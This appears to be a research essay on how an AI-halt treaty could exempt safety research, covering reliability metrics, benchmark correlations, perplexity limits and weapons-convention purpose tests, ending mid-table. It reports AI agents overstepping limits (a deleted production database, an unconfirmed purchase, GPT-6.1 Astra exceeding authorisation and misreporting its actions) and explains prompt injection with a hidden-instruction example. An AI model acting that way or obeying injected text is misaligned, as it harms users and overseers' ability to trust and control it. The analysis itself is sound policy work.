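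One likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them. METR acknowledges that very few of them are "punishing", in a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

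### Can do it once, can't do it every time

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

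Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Recent models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success more accurately. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

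Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures an agent's ability, while pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, measures its reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@5 above 99.99% but a pass^5 of only 59%.

These results seem to contradict the claim that reliability has driven the growth in time horizons, but the two papers use the word differently. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task as

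consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If training raises an agent's success rate from 10% to 90%, its consistency stays at 0.64, though any user would call it far more reliable. An exemption for "reliability research" would have to specify which meaning applies. Otherwise a company could claim it for a project whose main result was that ninefold increase.

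The study suggests that reliability doesn't come automatically with larger models. If it did, we would lose little by banning reliability research. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers used only two benchmarks and relied on an AI judge to detect broken rules.

### Resistance to prompt injection

Rabanser and colleagues classify prompt injection as a robustness problem, although they didn't test deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a customer could send the refund agent a letter containing an instruction in white text to forward other customers' bank details. The model receives its real instructions and the letter as one stream of tokens, so it can't tell them apart with certainty.

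An attacker can choose the input and try again after a failure. If a defence blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 0.7% chance of blocking all of 500 attempts, by the same calculation as for the 500-step task. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better. A bank therefore has good reason to keep agents away from customer accounts even when a defence scores well on a test.

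Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds in documents. They can also design the surrounding software so that an agent can't send money or data without approval after it has read untrusted text. Neither approach makes the model better at ordinary tasks, and the second may slow the agent down because it has to stop and ask. But either could make companies willing to give agents access to email, payments and medical records.

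The November version of Article VIII would almost certainly permit both, since neither brings superintelligence closer. The version published with the book would probably restrict the training method, because that version covers improvements in deployment efficiency.

### The argument about deployment

A small improvement in reliability can decide whether a company uses an agent. Suppose an agent handles refund claims for a shop, and each correct decision saves $5 in staff time while each wrong one costs $95. The agent pays for itself only if it is right more than 95% of the time. At 94% the shop loses a dollar per claim on average, and at 96% it gains a dollar. A gain of two percentage points would not count as a breakthrough on any capability test, but it could move thousands of jobs from people to agents. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time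 and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision.

For a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, the most important use of agents is AI research itself. METR investigated this use at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the acceleration is now due to AI. People still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. More reliable agents could do more of the work alone, and a method that keeps an agent on track through a long refund job may also keep it on track through a long experiment. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment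 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The case for allowing reliability research starts from the fact that companies don't wait for reliable agents. Rabanser and colleagues list three incidents:

- An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.
- OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
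- A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

OpenAI's own staff use agents heavily even though the agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The median researcher's daily agent use there in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. A ban on reliability research wouldn't take these systems out of use, and it would leave their users with more failures, some of them serious. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and recommends that evaluators examine everything an agent does during a task, not only its final result.

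Three incidents show that companies deploy unreliable agents, but they don't show that better agents would cause less harm overall. Total harm depends on the number of tasks, the failure rate and the damage each failure does. If research cut the failure rate by a factor of ten and companies responded by delegating twenty times as many tasks, accidents would double. Nobody has good figures for how much more companies would delegate. Under a halt, however, existing models would stay in use for years, so the benefit of fewer failures would last as long as the halt did. Officials could also forbid unattended agents in AI research without stopping work on agents that process refunds, although the underlying methods would overlap.

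### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits users set. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also described what it had done less accurately than its predecessor did.

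The case of GPT-6.1 Astra clearly shows the difference between reliability and alignment. OpenAI had made the model more persistent, and a persistent agent is more likely to look for a way around a restriction that blocks it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and honest reporting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that a separate incident on 20 September, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training, involved a different model.

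OpenAI then planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. Its alignment work was already growing. According to the company's figures through October, the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, growing fastest after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

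Suppose one of those researchers finds a training method that makes GPT-6.1 Astra ask before it exceeds its authority. The method doesn't make the model more capable, and may slightly reduce the number of tasks it completes. But by OpenAI's account, problems of this kind kept a more capable model from reaching customers, so the method could have a larger commercial effect than many capability projects.

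### Whether a definition should count deployment

Wider use is a capability effect, but a law doesn't have to restrict research for every capability effect. If a law counted wider deployment as a capability gain, it would treat a safety fix more harshly the more dangerous the unfixed product was. A method for a model already fit for release would change little and be allowed, while the method that GPT-6.1 Astra needed would count as a large advance. A regulator could end up demanding a fix before release while restricting research on it.

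Counting public releases would also miss much of the danger, because the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

A definition of capability that counted only what a model can do at its best would also miss differences in reliability. The agent with p = 0.99 finishes a 500-step job about once in 150 attempts, so in 500 attempts it would very probably succeed at least once. Judged by its best attempt, it is nearly as capable as the agent with p = 0.999. That standard makes no sense for moving money or running a month-long experiment on scarce chips, even where users can easily pick out the success, because each failure loses money or uses up chip time, and nobody could accept hundreds of failures.

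A better measure would be the longest task that an agent completes at a stated reliability, such as 80%, when mistakes have consequences. Officials would measure this whether or not anyone planned to sell the agent. The table applies this measure to four kinds of work.

| Work | Longest task at 80% success | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes, or better repair of them | Longer | Agents can work alone for longer |
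| Accurate estimates of the agent's own chance of success | Little change | Staff can take over the doubtful cases |
| Resistance to prompt injection | No change on ordinary inputs | Agents can handle private data and payments |
| Staying within authorised scope | No change, or shorter | Can decide whether a model is released |

All four kinds of work make agents easier to deploy, but only the kind in the first row also lets them complete longer tasks. A halt could restrict large gains in task length for general-purpose agents and allow the other work. This restriction would also hold back some safety improvements, since agents that make fewer mistakes do less harm, such as deleting databases. Officials could reduce that loss by allowing the work on agents built for a single job, such as handling refunds. They would also have to set the limit at task lengths that evaluators can measure, which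 meant below 16 hours for METR's earlier set of tasks.

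## Tests of effect: does a method raise safety more than capability?

Both versions of Article VIII cover only a method's effect on capability. An effect test could also include the method's effect on safety. Officials would permit a method if it made a model safer than the gain in capability alone would predict. Researchers call such an improvement differential safety progress.

Safety scores need to be compared with capability because some of them rise whenever models become more capable. For example, a larger model usually repeats fewer common misconceptions, so a company could train a larger model and present the result as progress on honesty. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and it tests which safety benchmarks make the practice possible.

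### Differential safety progress as a formula

Officials would first need to know how safety usually changes with capability. They could test many existing models, plot each model's safety score S against its capability score C, and fit a straight line. The slope b is the change in safety that usually comes with one extra unit of capability. If a method changes a model's scores by ΔS and ΔC, then

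D = ΔS − b · ΔC

and officials permit the method if D is above zero. When both scores are in standard deviations, b equals the ordinary correlation between them and lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose officials want to test two hypothetical methods. "Self-checking" trains a model to check each step of its work and fix its mistakes. "Declining" trains only the decision to say "I don't know". Officials can choose between a truthfulness benchmark, on which more capable models usually score higher (b = 0.8), and a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), on which more capable models usually score lower (b = −0.67). On both, a higher score means a safer model.

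| Method | Benchmark | Capability gain | Change in safety | Change predicted from capability | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Truthfulness | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.80 | −0.20 | Refuse |
| Declining | Truthfulness | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.08 | +0.22 | Permit |
| Self-checking | Sycophancy | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.67 | +0.37 | Permit |
| Declining | Sycophancy | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Refuse |

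Changing the benchmark reverses both verdicts. The rule also has a flaw, shown in the third row. Self-checking makes the model more sycophantic, but it passes because sycophancy usually gets even worse with a capability gain that large. Officials could prevent this by also requiring that ΔS be positive.

The rule has no upper limit on capability either. A method that raised capability by 3 and truthfulness by 2.5 would pass, because the predicted change in truthfulness is only 2.4. A treaty against superintelligence is supposed to prevent such large capability gains, so it would need a cap on ΔC as well. The formula would then apply only to methods below the cap.

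### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used 26 chat models from 2024 or earlier. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, called the first principal component (PC1). With the rescaled results in a table B that has one row per model,

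capability score of model i = (B · PC1)_i

Each model's score is the sum of its benchmark results, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight. This single score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. The listed scores range from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

They next compared the capability scores with scores on safety benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If no two models tie,

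ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If a safety benchmark puts five models in the same order as the capability score but swaps the top two, ρ is 0.9, or 90%.

The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

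| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers graduate-level science questions (also used in oversight research) | GPQA | 77.7% |
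| Wins users' votes against other chatbots | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoids stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoids bias when the question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
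| Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the most relevant to RLHF because both are designed to measure human preferences. Chatbot Arena uses votes from users, while MT-Bench uses an AI judge whose criteria are meant to match what people prefer. Ren and colleagues concluded that companies can raise these scores without making models safer.

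The 40% line doesn't work well for negative values. A correlation of −87.5% is below the line, but higher capability still strongly predicts a lower biosecurity score. A company couldn't use that benchmark to pass off a larger model as a safer one, which is the problem the paper addresses, but it could improve the score by making a model worse at everything. The formula for D corrects for this because b is negative, so officials would expect safety to rise when capability falls.

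Calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, depends heavily on the choice of measure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For a single stated confidence c and a true success rate p, it works out as

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

with lower values better. Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time is overconfident but scores 0.10, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with language models' accuracy. For a measure based on the first term alone, the figure was 20.1%.

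### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. In some cases the format mattered more than the concept, so two multiple-choice tests of different concepts had more in common than two tests of the same concept.

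They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found a 76.8% correlation with capability for BBQ's unambiguous questions but −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

These results suggest that the formula's C is much easier to define than its S. Capability benchmarks mostly move together, so one number can summarise them reasonably well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to choose safety benchmarks that don't simply track capability, and found that many of them barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. Averaging them into a general safety score would hide cases where a method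 improved one property and damaged another.

Benchmarks for agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four of them. One, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets

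F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of records that really are unsafe. With π at 52.7%, the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although it can't tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

How closely R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the scoring. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. With only nine models, that second correlation had been 0.85. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, went from −0.64 with seven models, an apparent trade-off, to almost zero with 18. The researchers ran each model only once and call their analysis exploratory, but an official who estimated b from seven or nine models could still easily get the sign wrong.

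*PropensityBench* (2025) offers some evidence that safe behaviour can be largely independent of capability. It tests whether agents choose to use dangerous abilities, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. However, it measures capability by ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. Researchers have thus used the same user votes to measure both safety and capability.

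### Testing one method on one model

An official can't infer what a method does to a particular model from a correlation across models. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation could arise because large companies have both the computing power to train capable models and the staff to make them pleasant to use, even if making a model more pleasant doesn't make it more capable. With InstructGPT, people much preferred the answers after RLHF, while most benchmark scores stayed level or fell. If user preference counted as safety, RLHF would have had a clearly positive D in 2022, even though preference and capability rise together across models.

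For a controlled comparison, officials would need three copies of the same starting model: one trained with the new method, one given the same amount of ordinary training, and one given ordinary training until its capability matches the first copy's. The numbers below are invented.

| Copy | Capability score | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of ordinary training | 50 | 60 |
| New method | 54 | 70 |
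| Ordinary training until capability matches | 54 | 63 |

The method raised truthfulness by 10 points in total. Three of those points also came with a capability gain achieved by other means, so

D = 70 − 63 = 7

This calculation doesn't need a slope from other companies' models, but it's only fair if all the copies have the same tools, prompting effort and number of attempts per question. Researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because luck in a single run could account for a few points. They may be unable to train a matched copy if the method produces an ability that ordinary training can't.

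DeepMind's study of process supervision came fairly close to this design. It had no copy matched for capability, but some methods differed so much more in flawed reasoning than in wrong answers that capability alone is an unlikely explanation.

Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can make a benchmark such as the Brier score informative, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing this. In early work on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures, researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. An official, unlike a research community, can require the controlled comparison as a condition of approval.

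### Can safety be separated from capability?

Besides criticising benchmarks, Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers should work instead on problems that will remain or get worse, such as jailbreaks and weapons knowledge. They are especially critical of alignment theory, which derives research topics from arguments about future AI. They think such arguments are a poor guide to which problems turn out to be distinct from capability.

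The main objection is that some important safety problems may not be separable from capability. In scalable oversight, for example, a judge that can catch a stronger system's mistakes can also be used to train a better model. The same problem arises when people use AI. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability to teach chemistry also helps people cause harm, and that safety depends on the users and setting as well as the system. A definition that left out all work that also raises capability could exclude the work a safe superintelligence would most depend on.

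Ren and colleagues' partial answer is that current tests of scalable oversight don't isolate any safety property, and that if dangerous failures of alignment persist in more capable models, existing alignment benchmarks don't capture them. This criticism of the benchmarks is a good reason to distrust claims of progress based on GPQA scores, but it doesn't show that the underlying problem will disappear as models improve. A high correlation among the chat models of 2024 is also weak evidence about a future model that knows exactly what its developers want but has other aims.

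Their advice on priorities also assumes that AI development continues. If scaling will make models more truthful anyway, safety researchers can reasonably work on something else. A halt would stop that improvement, so research on truthfulness would become more valuable, even though it is hard to separate from capability. A treaty that permitted only separable research would block that research.

I would therefore use separability to decide how closely to supervise a method and not whether it counts as safety research.

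### Pachocki's proposed limits

A simpler measure of effect came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

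where the sum covers all N tokens in the test text. Lower values are better. A value of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% on average (strictly, the geometric mean).

According to Mint's *Explained*, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column follows from the formula.

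| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | More new abilities, though OpenAI doesn't know which |

Measuring perplexity has an advantage over capping computing power. If researchers find a more efficient way to pretrain models, perplexity can fall without any increase in FLOP, so a cap on FLOP would miss the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

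Post-training would not count toward a limit on perplexity, because OpenAI measures the base model before post-training begins. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that most of the company's progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress.

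Measuring the finished model instead wouldn't solve this. RLHF can pull a model away from predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity could get worse while it becomes more useful. Pachocki thinks post-training mostly uses intelligence that pretraining has already created, so limiting the base model would also limit what post-training can elicit. Evidence from short training runs somewhat supports this, but a base model that is already below the limit may have a lot of ability that nobody has elicited yet.

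A perplexity limit would be unusually permissive for alignment researchers. It would restrict better pretraining but not RLHF, process supervision or training against prompt injection. Governments that also wanted to limit large gains from post-training would need one of the "other measurements", such as the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time.

Companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from a small amount of its own internal code, and other developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Nobody knows the lowest value that any model could reach. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining error, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. The proposal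 also doesn't say what the safety milestone is or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### How developers could game an effect test

The easiest way for developers to game such a test is to choose the benchmark after seeing the results. If a method does nothing and each of 20 independent safety benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Officials should therefore choose the benchmarks. They should also keep some of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

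Developers could also understate the new model's capability by testing it with poor prompts, few tools or only one attempt, which lowers ΔC and raises D whenever b is positive. If b is negative, as with sycophancy, they would gain by overstating capability. An independent team should therefore run the capability tests and try hard to get the best performance from every copy.

Bundling is harder to detect. A company could combine a new reasoning method with an ordinary filter for harmful requests and submit them as one safety method. D might well be positive for the package, even though the safety gain would come from the filter and the capability gain from the reasoning method. Officials would have to test each part separately. They would also have to add up the effects of successive submissions, because a company could otherwise split a large capability gain into ten small ones that each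 stay under the cap.

Safety scores can be misleading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that studies of fine-tuned models usually measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions. A developer can raise that score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Tests on harmless requests would reveal this, just as R-Judge's harmless records reveal the program that always answers "unsafe".

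A company could manipulate its model's perplexity by changing how much code like the test data it includes in pretraining. More would make the model look more advanced, and less would help keep its perplexity above a limit. The company could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and do the rest of the work in a stage that it calls post-training.

### The cost of testing and effects at larger scale

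An RLHF run the size of InstructGPT's takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Testing three copies with three random starting points each would require up to nine such runs, which would occupy 16 H100s for about a month. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group might have to commit its only cluster for the whole month. For a new pretraining method, the test could be impractical, since nine runs near the treaty's upper limit would use almost 10^25 FLOP in total.

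Detecting small effects also takes many test questions. If two models each get about 80% of questions right and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 12,800 questions. Using the same questions for both models helps, but officials still couldn't reliably detect a one-point gain with many existing benchmarks.

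Even a careful test describes only the models it includes. Process supervision, for example, clearly improved final answers only in OpenAI's larger study. Safety effects can also change. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of its time, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. The slope b would therefore need regular updating.

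An invented example shows how much can depend on extrapolation. A method raises capability by 0.02 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, 0.05 at 10^21 and 0.125 at 10^22. Its safety gain is 0.3 at every size, and b is 0.8. Officials want to know whether to allow it at 10^24 FLOP.

| Assumption about larger runs | Capability gain at 10^24 FLOP | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase adds another 0.075 | 0.275 | +0.08 | Permit |
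| Each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by 2.5 | 0.78 | −0.33 | Refuse |

The multiplying pattern fits all three small runs, while the additive one fits only the last step, so the official has reason to refuse. But three points aren't enough to show that the pattern continues. A run at 10^23 FLOP would be much more informative, but it would use the method at a larger scale before anyone knew whether it was safe to allow.

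## Tests of purpose: protective exemptions in the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Officials can't apply an effect test properly until they have results, and by then someone may already be using the method on a large scale. A purpose test avoids the delay, because a team can state what its research is for before it starts. Its weakness is that anyone can claim a good purpose.

Two arms control treaties have dealt with this problem for decades. An army needs a little nerve gas to test the masks and detectors that protect its soldiers, so a complete ban would also have stopped work on defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both make an exception for protective work. Only the chemical convention has inspectors who check how countries use the exception.

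### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of poisons. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

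Paragraph 9 of the same article lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research and medicine. They also include protective purposes, meaning those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons".

The same substance can therefore be legal or illegal. Police may use the tear gas CS to control a riot, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argue that the criterion applies to such gases as it does to any toxic chemical. In 2024 Ukraine asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, to look into an incident. OPCW (2025) reports that two laboratories found CS in samples Ukraine had collected. Whether anyone had broken the treaty also depended on who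 had used the gas and why.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar formula. It bans biological agents and toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic measures, such as vaccines, prevent disease.)

A rule based on purpose also covers things that nobody has invented yet. A treaty that banned a list of poisons would not cover a new one until governments amended the list, just as a ban that named RLHF would not cover DPO.

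The words "types and quantities" matter because intent is hard to prove. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions* explains that they give the definition an objective element, which protects against abuse of the test of intent. A laboratory that keeps 50 grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks could satisfy both tests. If it kept 50 tonnes, it would fail the objective one, however sincere its director was. (The International Court of Justice also considered scale, and not only stated aims, when it ruled on Japan's research whaling in 2014.)

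### How the exemption works for nerve agents

Schedule 1 of the chemical convention lists the chemicals under the tightest control, including nerve and blister agents. Countries may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets exact limits.

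| Where | Purposes | Limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Yes |
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | The national tonne; no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, and at most 500 litres in total for vessels larger than 5 litres | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective only | 10 kg a year | Yes |
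| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The limits on vessels are useful because inspectors can measure a vessel even when it is empty. They can see how much a facility could make, as well as how much it reports making.

The last row leaves out protective work. A university chemist who makes 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for cancer research doesn't have to declare it to the OPCW. A defence scientist who makes the same amount to test gas masks has to do so at a declared facility that inspectors can visit, probably because protective work involves the same skills, and often the same institutions, as weapons work. The treaty allows countries to do dangerous work for protective purposes, but under closer supervision.

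A country must submit a new facility's location, diagrams and an inventory of its equipment at least 180 days before work begins there. At least 90 days before each year starts, it declares what the facility will make, how much and for what purpose. After the year ends, it reports what the facility made, used, stored and shipped. Countries may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient can't pass them on to a third country.

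These reports let inspectors do a simple sum:

stock at the end = stock at the start + made + received − used − shipped

Suppose a facility starts the year with 3 kg, makes 8 kg, uses 5 kg in mask tests and ships 1 kg. It should have 5 kg left. If inspectors find 4.6 kg, the operator has to account for the missing 400 grams, whatever the facility's purpose. A dishonest operator could record the missing amount as used in tests. To make this harder, the annex provides for on-site monitoring instruments as well as visits. At the smaller facilities, inspectors also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose.

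OPCW (2024) reports that 24 countries had declared Schedule 1 facilities by October 2024. Inspectors visited 11 of these facilities that year and spent an average of 21 inspector-days on each, compared with about eight for an ordinary chemical plant. Britain has one small-scale facility, at the Porton Down defence laboratory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records an inspection there in 2025 with no unresolved issues. That year, 11 British organisations had licences to use Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, but only two of them could make any.

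The quantities exempted have stayed small. By July 2023, when the last declared stockpile was destroyed, countries had withdrawn 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from their old weapons stocks for permitted purposes, about 0.004% of the 70,494 tonnes they had declared in the most dangerous category.

The system works much less well when a country lies or says nothing. In 2024 the OPCW was still trying to establish whether Syria had declared its whole chemical weapons programme. A member that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection, but none did that year. Honest members can also be careless, and three missed the deadline for declaring their planned Schedule 1 production for 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

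### A purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and sets no limits on quantity. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, point out that a laboratory can quickly grow a large amount of a biological agent from a small one, so quantity thresholds have limited value. Members have agreed to exchange information each year about their defence research, but the agreement isn't legally binding and their submissions have generally been poor. Deciding whether a country is complying therefore depends largely on judging its intent.

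The Soviet Union exploited this weakness on a huge scale. In 1973, shortly after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, which outsiders took for a state pharmaceutical complex developing vaccines. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, describes it as a military-funded programme to develop new biological weapons. The disguise worked because vaccine production and weapons production overlap, and because a weapons plant in a city can look like any other building in a satellite image. Even after anthrax escaped from an illegal military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and caused an outbreak, Western governments learned the extent of the programme only between 1989 and 1992.

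From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have made purposes easier to check. Countries would have declared their defence programmes and certain high-containment laboratories, and a new organisation would have made up to 120 randomly selected visits a year. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to find small hidden projects and that visits could expose companies' secrets. It also argued that declaring defence programmes in full would reveal sensitive information about American defences, but that exempting sensitive work would let violators conceal weapons programmes.

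### The American projects disclosed in 2001

Six weeks later, the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American biodefence projects.

| Project | What it involved | Official justification | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
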